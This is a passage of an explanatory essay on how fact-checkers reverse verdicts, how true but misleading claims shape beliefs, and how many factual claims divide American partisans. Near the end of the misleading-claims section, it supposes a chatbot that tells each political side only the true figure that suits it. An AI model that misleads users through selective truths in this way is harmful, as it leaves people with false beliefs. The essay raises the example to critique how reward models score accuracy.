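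Cotton ranked the possibilities on Twitter on 16 February, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2021). He thought a natural origin was most likely, followed by an accident during legitimate research, then the escape of an engineered weapon, and he called a deliberate release "very unlikely". But Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist quoted in the Post's story, said that Cotton posted this after the story had gone online. Ebright also thought that Cotton had seemed open to the idea of biological warfare in an earlier Fox News interview. Al Tompkins, who taught journalism ethics at Poynter, watched the same interview and found Cotton "pretty nuanced".

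By April some fact-checkers were treating the creation of the virus and its escape from a laboratory as separate claims. Poynter (2020) called it "impossible" that scientists had created the virus but reported that it might have escaped. The Post's Fact Checker column also examined an accidental release, in a piece headlined "Was the new coronavirus accidentally released from a Wuhan lab? It's doubtful."

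On 15 September 2020 Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had worked at the University of Hong Kong, told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus that causes COVID-19 was "man-made" and "created in the lab". She also accused the Chinese government of releasing it intentionally. The next day, PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020) rated the man-made claim Pants on Fire, on the grounds that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation.

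Some of the experts he quoted were less certain. Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, had said that the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation. A spokeswoman for the World Health Organization (WHO) had called an animal origin "probable, likely". Funke had good reasons to distrust Yan's work. Yan had posted her paper on an open website instead of publishing it in a journal, and its backers had links to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. These were reasons to doubt her evidence, but they couldn't establish that her conclusion was false. Funke did note that the science hadn't ruled out an accidental escape.

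Facebook went further on 8 February 2021 when, after consulting the WHO and others, it began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It described the change in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page it kept updating.

On 2 May the science writer Nicholas Wade published a long article arguing for a lab leak, and on 14 May 18 biologists called in the journal *Science* for an investigation that took both a leak and a natural origin seriously. PolitiFact withdrew its rating of Yan's claim on 17 May. Its editors explained that more researchers now disputed the assertion that the virus could not have been manipulated. They removed the fact-check from their database, kept the text online, and described Yan's claim as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". On 26 May Facebook lifted its ban, which had lasted 107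 days.

The Post corrected its story on 28 May, removing "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus". It also changed the headline to call Cotton's theory "fringe".

In place of the Yan verdict, PolitiFact pointed readers to *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus* (Kim and Kertscher, 2021), a long report that treated a leak and engineering as separate questions. On engineering, the virologist Robert Garry argued that the virus differed from its closest known relative, which the Wuhan laboratory had sequenced, by about 1,200 genetic letters, too many for laboratory experiments to have produced. Other scientists replied that a skilled team might leave no trace of its work. The microbiologist David Relman answered, "I have no idea. Nor does anyone else."

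Senator Rand Paul accused Fauci's agency of funding "gain-of-function" research (experiments that make a virus more capable) in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. The dispute was partly about terminology, and scientists who read one of the papers in question disagreed about whether the term applied because its definition had narrowed over the years. None of them thought the experiments in that paper had produced the pandemic virus.

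Critics have also sometimes confused the claim that the virus leaked from a lab with the claim that people made it. News Literacy Project's *The media's dismissal of the Wuhan lab theory* cites Facebook's ban and PolitiFact's Pants on Fire rating as dismissals of a leak, but both were about the claim that people had made the virus. Moderators may also have removed posts that alleged only a leak, but Rosen's wording didn't require it. Of the three reversals in May 2021, only PolitiFact's concerned a fact-check, while the others concerned a news story and a company rule.

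The Post's fact-check did address an accidental leak. Glenn Kessler, who wrote it with Sarah Cahlan, disowned the headline in 2025, telling The Editors, a website run by the journalist Ira Stoll, that he had been "completely wrong". According to Fox News, he had added "It's doubtful" to the headline himself, and Cahlan had objected after publication. Kessler may be too hard on himself, because "doubtful" left room for a leak and nobody has yet established that one happened.

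### Where the question stands now

On 25 January 2025 the CIA announced that it considered a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one, though it had low confidence in this judgement and still considered both plausible. Fortune (2025) explained that low confidence indicates deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the change was not based on new intelligence and that the agency had finished the work under the Biden administration, before Trump's CIA director released it.

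American agencies remain split over the origin of COVID-19. Hart (2026), in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that argues for a leak, quotes an intelligence memo of 17 January 2025 that a lawsuit made public. In the memo, the FBI leaned towards a research accident with moderate confidence, and the CIA and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such assessments, still favoured natural contact with an animal.

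The WHO's advisory group of 27 scientists published its conclusions in June 2025 in *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The group thought that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. WHO (2025) added that the group had never received much of the information it needed. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence pointed to animals. However, peer-reviewed studies can only use shared data, which do not include Wuhan's laboratory records.

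The Trump White House's page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of COVID-19. In June 2026 the office of the Director of National Intelligence released documents under a heading that blamed American-funded research in Wuhan. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026) pointed out that the White House page contains no new scientific study and mostly restates a 2024 congressional report.

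| Claim | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The virus spread naturally from animals to people | WHO's group thinks most of the evidence supports it; four US agencies lean towards it |
| It escaped in a research accident | Three US agencies lean towards it; WHO's group can't rule it out |
| Scientists engineered it | Almost every US agency thought this unlikely in an assessment declassified in 2023; WHO's group found no evidence of manipulation |
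| Someone developed it as a weapon | Every US agency rejected this in the same assessment |

The finding about manipulation comes from a summary in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (2025), by Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues. They have a stake in the answer because they wrote the 2020 paper that Funke relied on.

PolitiFact's revised description of Yan's claim, "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", still fits, but Pants on Fire does not, because the question, though it has an answer, remains open. According to a 2023 intelligence memo that Hart quotes, the most helpful evidence would be information that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. Any such records are in China, which has not cooperated, so officials told Fortune that the question may never be resolved.

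### Two reversals that hurt Democrats

PolitiFact's ratings of Barack Obama's promise about health insurance went from its best label to its worst. In October 2008, as a candidate, Obama said that people who liked their health plan could keep it. PolitiFact rated this True because it accurately described his proposal. In August 2009, with bills before Congress, PolitiFact rated it Half True, since employers could still change or drop a plan whatever the law said. It rated a similar statement Half True in June 2012.

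In the autumn of 2013, insurers sent cancellation letters to about 4 million people. Obama then said he had promised only that people could keep plans that hadn't changed since the law passed. PolitiFact rated that claim Pants on Fire, and in December it named his original promise its Lie of the Year.

The letters were new evidence, but they were partly foreseeable. The law exempted existing policies from its new standards only while they stayed much the same. In its 2010 regulations, the administration estimated that 40 to 67 percent of people who bought their own insurance changed policies within a year, and so would lose the exemption. A deeper problem with the 2008 rating was that PolitiFact judged a description of a plan, while most people who heard the promise would have taken it as a forecast about their own insurance. Uscinski and Butler's objection to rating predictions applies here.

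In the other case, PolitiFact formally withdrew a rating. In July 2014 John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, said that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out" of Syria, and PolitiFact rated this Mostly True. International inspectors had confirmed the removal of the stocks that Syria had declared, but they couldn't confirm that it had declared everything. In April 2017 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. PolitiFact retracted the rating the same week, explaining that Syria had either concealed some weapons or made new ones from other chemicals.

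### Why the verdicts changed

Journalists reversed these verdicts for different reasons, and some of the reasons reflect badly on them while others don't.

| Original verdict | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kerry on Syria: Mostly True (2014) | PolitiFact withdrew it in 2017 | New evidence |
| Obama on health plans: True (2008) | PolitiFact made the promise its Lie of the Year in 2013 | New evidence, after a rating of a forecast |
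| Yan on a man-made virus: Pants on Fire (2020) | PolitiFact withdrew it in 2021 | Certainty beyond the evidence |
| Facebook's ban on "man-made" (2021) | Facebook lifted it after 107 days | Certainty beyond the evidence |
| Cotton's theory: "debunked" (2020) | The Post corrected it in 2021 | A verdict on a stronger claim than he made |

New evidence will overturn some careful verdicts, and it can also make two fact-checkers disagree if one published a few days before the other. Health authorities first called masks unnecessary, then changed their advice after learning that people without symptoms could spread the virus. FactCheck.org's *When the Science Is Messy* also lists masks among the topics on which scientists disagreed, usually because they lacked solid data.

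The COVID-19 reversals are different because little of the evidence had changed. Ebright told the Democrat-Gazette that everything available in May 2021 had been available a year earlier. He favoured the leak theory, so he had an interest in saying this, but PolitiFact's own note also cited no discovery, only more disagreement among researchers. That is a fair reason for journalists to change a verdict, since they can't analyse a genome themselves. But the earlier verdict, which relied on those researchers, expressed more certainty than some of them had.

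PolitiFact's editors knew about this risk. Four months before the Yan verdict, Holan (2020) admitted in *Top 10 uncertainties about the coronavirus* that when fact-checkers have to correct false claims strongly, "sometimes the data limitations get lost in the discussion."

PolitiFact also handled two nearly identical claims differently on the same day. It withdrew the rating of Yan's claim that the virus was "man-made" but kept the False rating of the Natural News claim that scientists had "engineered" it, calling that claim unsubstantiated. PolitiFact should have rated both claims False if the burden of proof lies with the speaker, or withdrawn both ratings if False means that the evidence shows otherwise. Neither a reader nor a reward model trained on the labels could infer which meaning applied. PolitiFact had no rating for unresolved claims, so the editors could describe Yan's claim accurately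 only by withdrawing its rating.

### How often it happens

No one seems to have published a rate of reversals. The International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to correct mistakes openly, so the raw data exists, but someone would have to separate changed verdicts from corrections of misspelt names and count the verdicts that stood. If PolitiFact had reversed its verdicts in even 100 of the 10,710 articles that Lee and colleagues collected, the rate would still have been under 1 percent.

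A low reversal rate wouldn't show that fact-checkers rarely make mistakes, because they reverse only the mistakes that someone notices and that they admit. People are also more likely to re-examine a fact-check of a famous claim than one of a minor remark by a state legislator.

A collection of reversed fact-checks also cannot show which party is misjudged at a higher rate. Suppose a fact-checker gives 1,000 ratings of "false" to Republicans and 300 to Democrats, and 1 percent of each are wrong. A critic who gathered the errors would find ten against Republicans and three against Democrats, even though the error rate was the same. A better test would have people from both parties recheck a random sample of old verdicts against what is known now, without seeing the original ratings.

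### Politics or self-correction

Cotton thinks politics explains the COVID-19 verdicts. He told the Democrat-Gazette that journalists rejected the theory "because I was the one saying it", and because it might have helped Trump win re-election. The reversals came four months after Trump left office, which gives his view some support. Others agreed in part. David Leonhardt of The New York Times called the early dismissals groupthink that polarisation had made worse. The columnist Jonathan Chait, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, wrote that journalists had answered Trump's dissembling "with false certainty of their own", but he also blamed Trump and his allies for blurring an accidental leak with much wilder ideas.

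The Post and PolitiFact conceded the point in 2021, when a Democrat was president and the concession helped Republican senators. They would have had no reason to do so if verdicts simply followed party. PolitiFact also gave Obama its harshest title while he was in office. A weaker version of Cotton's charge, that journalists demand less evidence before dismissing an idea when they distrust its promoters, is more plausible. Tompkins thought this had happened to the leak theory, which "got lumped in" because Trump's circle had spread so many conspiracy stories. Five cases are too few to show how common this is, or whether it affects conservatives more.

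Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, took a more hopeful view in a 2021 essay for Poynter. She argued that scientists revise early answers as they learn more, and that fact-checkers should do the same and be humble about what they know. Her argument fits the advice on masks and Kerry's claim about Syria well. It doesn't explain the Post's mistake about Cotton, because by the paper's own wording nobody had determined the virus's origin in February 2020 either. The Post could have avoided that error when it published, and it took 15 months to correct it. Kessler's co-author questioned his headline when it came out, and Kessler publicly disowned it five years later.

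Fact-checkers correct themselves, but sometimes late and after outside pressure. A developer who trained a reward model on PolitiFact's archive at the end of 2020 would have taught it to treat an unproven claim as ridiculous, and PolitiFact's later withdrawal of the verdict would not have changed the model until someone retrained it. Verdicts with a stated probability would have done less damage, and researchers could score them over time as they do with an AI system's stated confidence.

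Fact-checkers can also choose a claim they can settle. In January 2025 the Daily Mail reported that the CIA now said COVID "DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback rated the headline as misrepresenting its source, because the CIA had low confidence in its judgement and still thought both a lab origin and a natural one possible. It did not rate the leak theory itself, so its verdict would stand even if the virus were later proved to have leaked.

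## Claims that are true but misleading

Suppose a state recorded 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2019, 500 in 2021 and 450 in 2024. An opposition candidate says violent crime has risen 12.5 percent since 2019. The governor says it has fallen 10 percent since 2021. Both statements are true, but they support opposite conclusions about the governor's record on crime.

A true but misleading claim is literally accurate but leads its audience to a false conclusion. Someone who hears only the candidate may conclude that crime is still rising, while someone who hears only the governor may conclude that the state is safer than it was before 2021. Speakers can encourage such conclusions in several ways, which often overlap.

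| Method | Example | What the audience may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Selective emphasis: choosing the true facts that suit a story | "Up 12.5 percent since 2019" | Crime is still rising |
| Missing context: leaving out a fact that people need to interpret the claim | "Down 10 percent since 2021", without saying that 2021 was a peak | Crime is lower than it used to be |
| Implied cause: placing two facts together so that one seems to explain the other | "Down 10 percent since the governor hired more police" | The new police reduced crime |

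Nobody in this example disputes the police figures. If neighbouring states saw the same 10 percent fall without hiring more police, the new police probably don't explain the fall, but the governor's sentence would still be accurate.

### How much effect such claims have

In a study published in *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared false posts about COVID-19 vaccines with posts that discouraged vaccination without being false. They examined links that Americans saw on Facebook from January to March 2021, as the vaccines were first becoming available.

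The researchers reasoned that a post changes behaviour widely only if many people see it and it persuades those who do, so they estimated exposure and persuasion separately. To measure persuasion, they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and tested how each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health reliably predicted its effect. They then used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed links, and weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

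In a hypothetical example, a false headline lowers vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points among the 2 percent of users who see it, and a milder headline lowers them by 0.3 points among the 50 percent who see it. Averaged over all users, the false headline lowers intentions by 0.03 points and the milder one by 0.15 points, five times as much.

The real difference was much larger, as CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reported.

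| | Flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation | Unflagged but sceptical of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect on people who saw it | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intention per American Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The flagged links made up only 0.3 percent of 2.7 billion views, or one view for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. One Chicago Tribune headline, which began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article.

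Allen, Watts and Rand measured intentions to get vaccinated, not whether people ended up with false beliefs, so the 46-fold difference does not show how much misleading claims matter compared with false ones. MIT Sloan's release describes the unflagged headlines as misleading, but an accurate, carefully worded headline about a rare side effect could also lower intentions and count towards the 2.28 points. Some unknown part of that total therefore comes from headlines that misled nobody.

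Facebook also cut the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, so the low exposure of flagged links may partly reflect the fact-checkers' success. But even if people would otherwise have seen those links ten times as often, the unflagged ones would still have had more than four times the effect. Adding up the effects of many headlines may also overstate the total if the tenth alarming headline a person sees matters less than the first. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without the unflagged content. The estimate is uncertain partly because people who say in a survey that they intend to get vaccinated don't always do so.

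Allen also cited the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election, which was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The headline omitted that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### True articles in misleading company

People can also mislead by sharing an article, whatever its publisher intended. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, studied this with links shared between May 2018 and November 2021 by a panel of American Twitter users matched to voter records. They looked for mainstream articles that people who shared fake news were unusually likely to share, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets. They defined fake news as anything from sites that NewsGuard's journalists had found to publish false content regularly.

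Goel and colleagues used software to reduce each article to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". They then counted the statements that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Articles shared alongside fake news contained 0.94 such statements on average, compared with 0.58 for the others. After adjusting for the partisanship of each article's audience, they found that the odds of containing at least one such statement were 1.24 times as high for articles shared alongside fake news.

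The difference is modest, and the 0.58 shows that ordinary news often matches by accident. Some of the remaining gap could come from people's interests. Someone who follows vaccine news closely may share both fake and genuine articles about vaccines, and those will use similar phrases. A matching statement also isn't necessarily false. Goel and colleagues write that a narrative such as "vaccines harm people" can't be judged true or false by itself, presumably because it doesn't specify how many people are harmed or how badly.

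Their examples are better evidence that people put true articles to misleading use. In 2017 NPR, the American public radio network, reported that mutated strains from the polio vaccine were causing more paralysis than wild polio. People who had shared anti-vaccine fake news later shared the story as an argument against vaccines, including the new ones for COVID-19. In 2020, people shared a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots to support the claim that fraud would decide that year's election. One of them stressed that "Even The NY Times agreed". The researchers also checked 100 tweets in which users with a history of sharing fake news linked to trustworthy outlets. Only three criticised the article or its publisher.

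The NPR and Times articles became misleading when someone applied them, unchanged, to a different question, so an answer key with a verdict for each sentence can't account for the problem.

Other headlines are likely to mislead from the start. Goel and colleagues use a Washington Post headline from November 2022 as an example, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". Suppose a town has 90,000 vaccinated people, of whom 18 die, and 10,000 unvaccinated people, of whom 10 die. Vaccinated people make up 64 percent of the deaths, but unvaccinated people were five times as likely to die. A reader who doesn't know how many people were vaccinated can easily conclude that the vaccine doesn't work. The Post later changed the headline.

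### How fact-checkers and Community Notes handle them

Fact-checkers rate many of these claims in the middle of their scales, so both statements about the crime rate would probably get something like Half True from PolitiFact or Three Pinocchios from The Washington Post. These labels also cover claims that are partly wrong, so someone who sees only "Half True" can't tell whether the number was false or the speaker picked a convenient starting year. Fact-checkers also agree with one another least on ratings in the middle of the scale.

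Facebook gave its fact-checkers a separate "missing context" rating in August 2020. Poynter (2020) reported the company's example, a video clip edited to turn a politician's conditional support for a measure into unconditional support. By 2021, the rating covered content that "may mislead without additional context". Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, updated in May 2024, defines it more strictly as content that "implies a false claim without directly stating it", such as a correlation presented as a cause when the causal claim is verifiably false.

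The later wording is better because it requires the fact-checker to identify a false claim and show that the post implies it, whereas almost any statement may mislead somebody. The candidate's statement about crime would qualify if it implied that crime was still rising, since the 2021 figure refutes that. The governor's hint about the police would qualify only if someone could show that hiring them had made no difference. In practice, both might have gone unlabeled, because Meta generally exempted politicians' speech from fact-checking.

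Meta's missing-context rating had milder consequences than False. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says that the company generally labels posts that are missing context but doesn't limit their distribution. However, Meta's *How fact-checking works* says that Meta stops suggesting a post to users once a fact-checker has rated it, which "significantly reduces" how many people see it.

On X, people who propose a note on a misleading post can tick missing context as one of their reasons. Ticking it doesn't help the note appear, because the algorithm uses people's ratings. A note pointing out the 2021 peak would need approval from the candidate's supporters, and one pointing out the lower rate in 2019 would need approval from the governor's. Mantzarlis found that note writers on Meta's platforms don't always supply the context people need.

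### The BMJ and Lead Stories

In 2021 the BMJ, a medical journal, and a fact-checker clashed over an article in which the fact-checker had found no false statement. The article, published on 2 November, was an investigation headlined "Covid-19: Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial". Its main source, Brook Jackson, had worked for two weeks at Ventavia, a contractor that ran some of the trial's sites. The article reported allegations that Ventavia had stored vaccines at the wrong temperature, mislabelled specimens and possibly let staff learn which participants had received the vaccine.

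Eight days later Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that Meta paid, rated the article as missing context. In *The British Medical Journal Did NOT Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports*, Miller (2021) argued that the flaws didn't disqualify the trial's results and that Pfizer had reviewed them. Facebook then warned people who shared the BMJ's article that it could mislead. It also told the administrators of one group that a post linking to the article was "partly false", a harsher rating than Lead Stories had given.

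Lead Stories' best argument, made in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* (Miller, 2021), was that the allegations concerned three of the trial's 153 sites and the BMJ's headline didn't indicate this. Miguel Hernán, a Harvard epidemiologist, independently made the same criticism and thought the errors probably made the vaccine look worse than it was. Lead Stories also said that the BMJ hadn't asked Pfizer, Ventavia or the Food and Drug Administration to respond before it published. When Lead Stories did ask, Ventavia denied that Jackson had worked on the Pfizer trial, but Lead Stories published a letter that proved she had.

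Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) defended the label by pointing to what readers had concluded from the BMJ article. The Twitter account for Russia's rival vaccine said that Pfizer had "falsified data", which the BMJ had not reported. A French politician called for France to suspend the Pfizer vaccine, and a fake news site used the article to support an invented story about the arrest of Pfizer's chief executive. Lead Stories argued that a publisher has made a mistake if its work leads many readers to conclusions it never stated.

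The BMJ's editors answered that the article had passed external peer review and that Lead Stories had identified no errors in it. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, they called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" (The BMJ, *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*). Coombes and Davies (2022), in *Facebook versus the BMJ*, objected that Lead Stories had called the journal a "news blog", stamped "Flaws Reviewed" across a picture of the article and published its fact-check at a web address containing "hoax-alert". They also objected to the use of Jackson's tweets, which she had posted after the article appeared. Lead Stories had noted that she didn't "express unreserved support" for COVID vaccines and cited her criticism of a Sesame Street episode in which Big Bird gets one.

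The journal couldn't get an independent ruling from Meta, which told publishers to appeal to the fact-checker that had rated them. Gary Schwitzer, who ran a website that graded health journalism, told Coombes and Davies that a company paid to find problems is under pressure to find them, and that a supposedly objective fact-check was "subject to individual reviewer opinion". He added that fact-checkers often miss articles that really are misleading, such as those that report only relative risk. If an article says only that a drug doubles a risk, the drug sounds much more dangerous than it is when the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million.

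Lead Stories was right that the BMJ's headline could mislead, since a reader could reasonably have taken "Pfizer's vaccine trial" to mean all or most of the trial. The BMJ was also right in much of its criticism of the fact-check. The words "hoax-alert" could just as reasonably have led someone to think that the BMJ had published a hoax, though Lead Stories never claimed it had.

### Whether anyone can judge this neutrally

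David Rand told MIT Sloan that journalists should ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions". By this test, a claim is misleading if people who see it end up with a false belief more often than people who don't. Researchers could measure that with a survey experiment instead of relying on a fact-checker's taste, whichever party the claim favours.

The invented results below illustrate such an experiment on the crime figures. Each group sees something different, and everyone then answers questions that have definite answers in the police figures.

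| Wrong belief | Saw nothing | Saw "up 12.5 percent since 2019" | Saw "down 10 percent since 2021" | Saw all three figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime was higher in 2024 than in 2021 | 40% | 65% | 5% | 5% |
| Crime was lower in 2024 than in 2019 | 40% | 5% | 65% | 5% |

Each claim corrects one mistaken belief and spreads the other. A researcher who asked only about 2021 would report that the candidate misled people and the governor informed them, and one who asked only about 2019 would report the reverse. This is the strongest argument for the view that whether a claim is misleading depends on what a judge considers relevant. Measuring what audiences believe still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose which beliefs to measure.

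Researchers can reduce this problem by letting both parties write questions, as long as each question has an answer in records that both accept. They could then say neutrally that a claim makes people more likely to be wrong about a particular point. But they couldn't neutrally combine the results into a single verdict, because that requires deciding whether the recent trend matters more than the comparison with 2019. They also couldn't score answers about the implied claim about the police unless someone had studied whether the hiring worked.

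The test supports part of what Lead Stories did with the BMJ's article. Researchers could ask readers of the headline roughly what share of the trial's sites the allegations concerned. The undisputed answer is about 2 percent. If most readers guessed far higher, the missing number was relevant by any standard. Jackson's opinion of Big Bird wouldn't correct a false belief about the trial, so the test gives no reason to include it.

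Lead Stories didn't survey readers, and its examples of misreadings were a small selection from nearly 124,000 likes, shares and comments. People who post angrily about an article aren't typical of its readers. Its stated standard was also too broad, because readers can correctly infer things an author didn't write. Some people will also misread anything if it helps their cause. A fair test needs a representative sample and a threshold for how many readers must be misled, and the threshold is another choice that facts alone can't settle.

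Allen, Watts and Rand described a similar choice for platforms, which have to weigh free expression against the harm of misleading but factual stories. They called this "an extremely challenging normative question", according to Penn Engineering. People who disagree about what platforms should do can still agree on what a headline led readers to believe.

An AI system that asserts only what is true could still mislead people with the crime figures. A chatbot could tell the candidate's supporters that crime is up 12.5 percent and the governor's supporters that it is down 10 percent, and both statements would be true. A reward model that checked each sentence against the police records would score both answers as accurate. Scoring the accuracy of what users believe afterwards would catch the problem, at least for questions that can be answered from the records. The chatbot could also give all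 three figures in one sentence, though its developer would still have to decide whether 2019 is the right year to start.

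## How large a share of factual claims is politically contested

The larger the share of factual claims that divide people by party, the more often a developer would have to make choices like that one. Nobody has measured the share, and it depends on which claims you count.

Suppose a town's newspaper prints 1,000 factual statements in a week, including football scores, opening hours and court dates. Fifty of them concern politics, and the town's Democrats and Republicans disagree about ten of those. The paper's fact-checker examines five statements, four of which are among the disputed ten. Contested statements then make up 1 percent of everything printed, 20 percent of the political statements and 80 percent of the checked ones.

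Anyone can make the first of these figures as small as they like by counting more facts that nobody disputes, such as the distance between any two lamp posts. This shrinks the contested share without settling any disputes. A share is only informative if it covers claims that people have some reason to make or ask about.

### Claims in public, and claims that someone picked

The best-known figure for public claims comes from Meta, which reported that political content made up about 6 percent of what American users saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and less than 3 percent in a later analysis, according to Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. Meta counted views of posts, many of which state opinions or ask for votes, so the share that made a disputed factual claim about politics must have been smaller. But the count would miss a disputed claim about vaccines, for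 example, if Meta didn't class it as political.

Fact-checkers see a very different mix of claims. PolitiFact published about four articles a day between 2016 and 2022, choosing from everything American politicians and social media users said and favouring claims that seemed doubtful. If half of all fact-checks started a partisan dispute, we would learn how often fact-checkers pick divisive claims, but very little about what share of all claims is divisive.

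Community Notes writers on X are even more selective. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by March 2025, 1 percent of the contributors allowed to write notes had written 31.2 percent of them. When ordinary users asked for a note on a post, someone proposed one only 12.5 percent of the time.

Writers ticked factual error as a reason in 56.4 percent of notes, and misrepresentation or missing context in 61.7 percent. So in more than four notes in ten the writer didn't allege a factual error, though some of those writers objected that the post had presented an unverified claim as fact.

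### Why two counts of noted posts differ

Two research teams have sorted the posts that attract notes by topic, and one found nearly twice as much politics as the other.

| | Renault and colleagues | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
|---|---|---|
| Noted posts classed as political | 35.1% | 65.2% |
| Period | January 2023 to June 2024 | Up to 1 March 2025 |
| Language | English | All languages, machine-translated into English |
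| Posts | 162,228, by users whose party the researchers could infer | About 616,000 that were still online |
| Class counted as political | "Politics" | "News and Social Concern" |

Renault and colleagues sampled mainly people who follow political accounts. These people presumably post about politics more than most, which should have raised the study's figure, if anything.

Timing probably explains some of the gap, because only the second sample covers the last months of the 2024 presidential campaign. Language can't explain much of it. If half of the posts in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample were in English and 35.1 percent of those were political, 95 percent of the posts in other languages would have to be political to bring the total to 65.2 percent.

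The classifiers probably matter most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used "political" as shorthand for a class that includes social issues and newsworthy events generally. The words that most distinguish it include "Trump" and "election", but also "Hamas", "Ukraine" and "police", so a post that gave the wrong date for a missile strike would most likely count as political. Renault and colleagues used a different set of topics, with 12.7 percent of posts in science, 7.8 percent in health, 5.3 percent in the economy and 39.1 percent in none of the named topics. Some of the war and crime news may be in that last group.

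Vaccines show how arbitrary the line between political and non-political posts can be. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first sorted posts into categories, and "vaccine" was one of the words that marked the fitness and health category, which they don't count as political. They then sorted the political posts again with a model trained on party manifestos, and "vaccine" was the leading word in a category about expanding the welfare state.

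I wouldn't use either percentage to estimate the share of political claims that are disputed or the share of disputed claims that are political, because both describe what a self-selected group of volunteers chose to annotate. In both samples, much of what volunteers challenged wasn't about party politics. Sport was the second-largest topic in the larger sample, with 6.3 percent of posts.

### How many survey questions divide the parties

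Surveys offer a cleaner test because supporters of both parties answer the same question. In *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, Roush and Sood (2023) gathered 187 factual questions from 47 American surveys conducted between 1986 and 2016, on subjects such as unemployment, deaths in the Iraq War and the causes of global warming. For each question, they compared the shares of Democrats and Republicans who answered correctly.

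The average partisan gap was 6.5 percentage points, and fewer than a third of the gaps exceeded 10 points. On 28 percent of the questions, partisans were less likely than their opponents to know a fact that flattered their own side. These reversed gaps count as negative numbers, which lowers the average. The average gap regardless of direction was 9.2 points, which is a better measure of how differently the parties answer.

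Even that probably overstates the gap for political facts in general, because the questions weren't a random sample. Most came from researchers who expected partisan gaps and went looking for them. Vague answer options such as "got better" or "stayed about the same" also widened the gaps by about 6.6 points, since two people who know the same unemployment figure can describe it differently. When Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) removed features that encourage guessing from survey questions, the gaps shrank by roughly 40 percent. (Paying people for correct answers has narrowed them too, by varying amounts.)

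A small gap doesn't mean the parties agree, though. On average, only about 42 percent of each party's supporters got these questions right. The method also misses cases where the parties are wrong in opposite directions. If unemployment stayed flat and 40 percent of each party's supporters said so, Roush and Sood would record a gap of zero even if most of the other Democrats said it fell and most of the other Republicans said it rose.

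The study also deliberately left out a common type of survey question, which asks how "the economy" has done without saying whether that means jobs, prices or the stock market. Partisan gaps on those questions averaged 15 points. Leaving them out was right for a study of knowledge, since they have no single correct answer, but people argue about the economy in these terms and will ask chatbots about it in the same way.

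Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied public disputes over science, made a similar argument about scientific facts. In 2015, he wrote that topics that split Democrats and Republicans, like climate change, are rare exceptions. The parties have much the same views about the risks of medical X-rays and mobile phone radiation, for example, though either could have become a party issue. He didn't choose his topics at random, so "rare" is his judgement, not a measured proportion. Kahan also found that Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on questions about what climate scientists believe, though they disagreed about whether people are warming the planet.

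### Why most Americans think the parties can't agree

These results would surprise most Americans. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 9,482 adults, 80 percent said that Republican and Democratic voters disagree about basic facts as well as policies on important issues. *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (Shearer, 2025) reports that the figure was 83 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans, and that it had barely changed since Pew asked a similar question in 2016.

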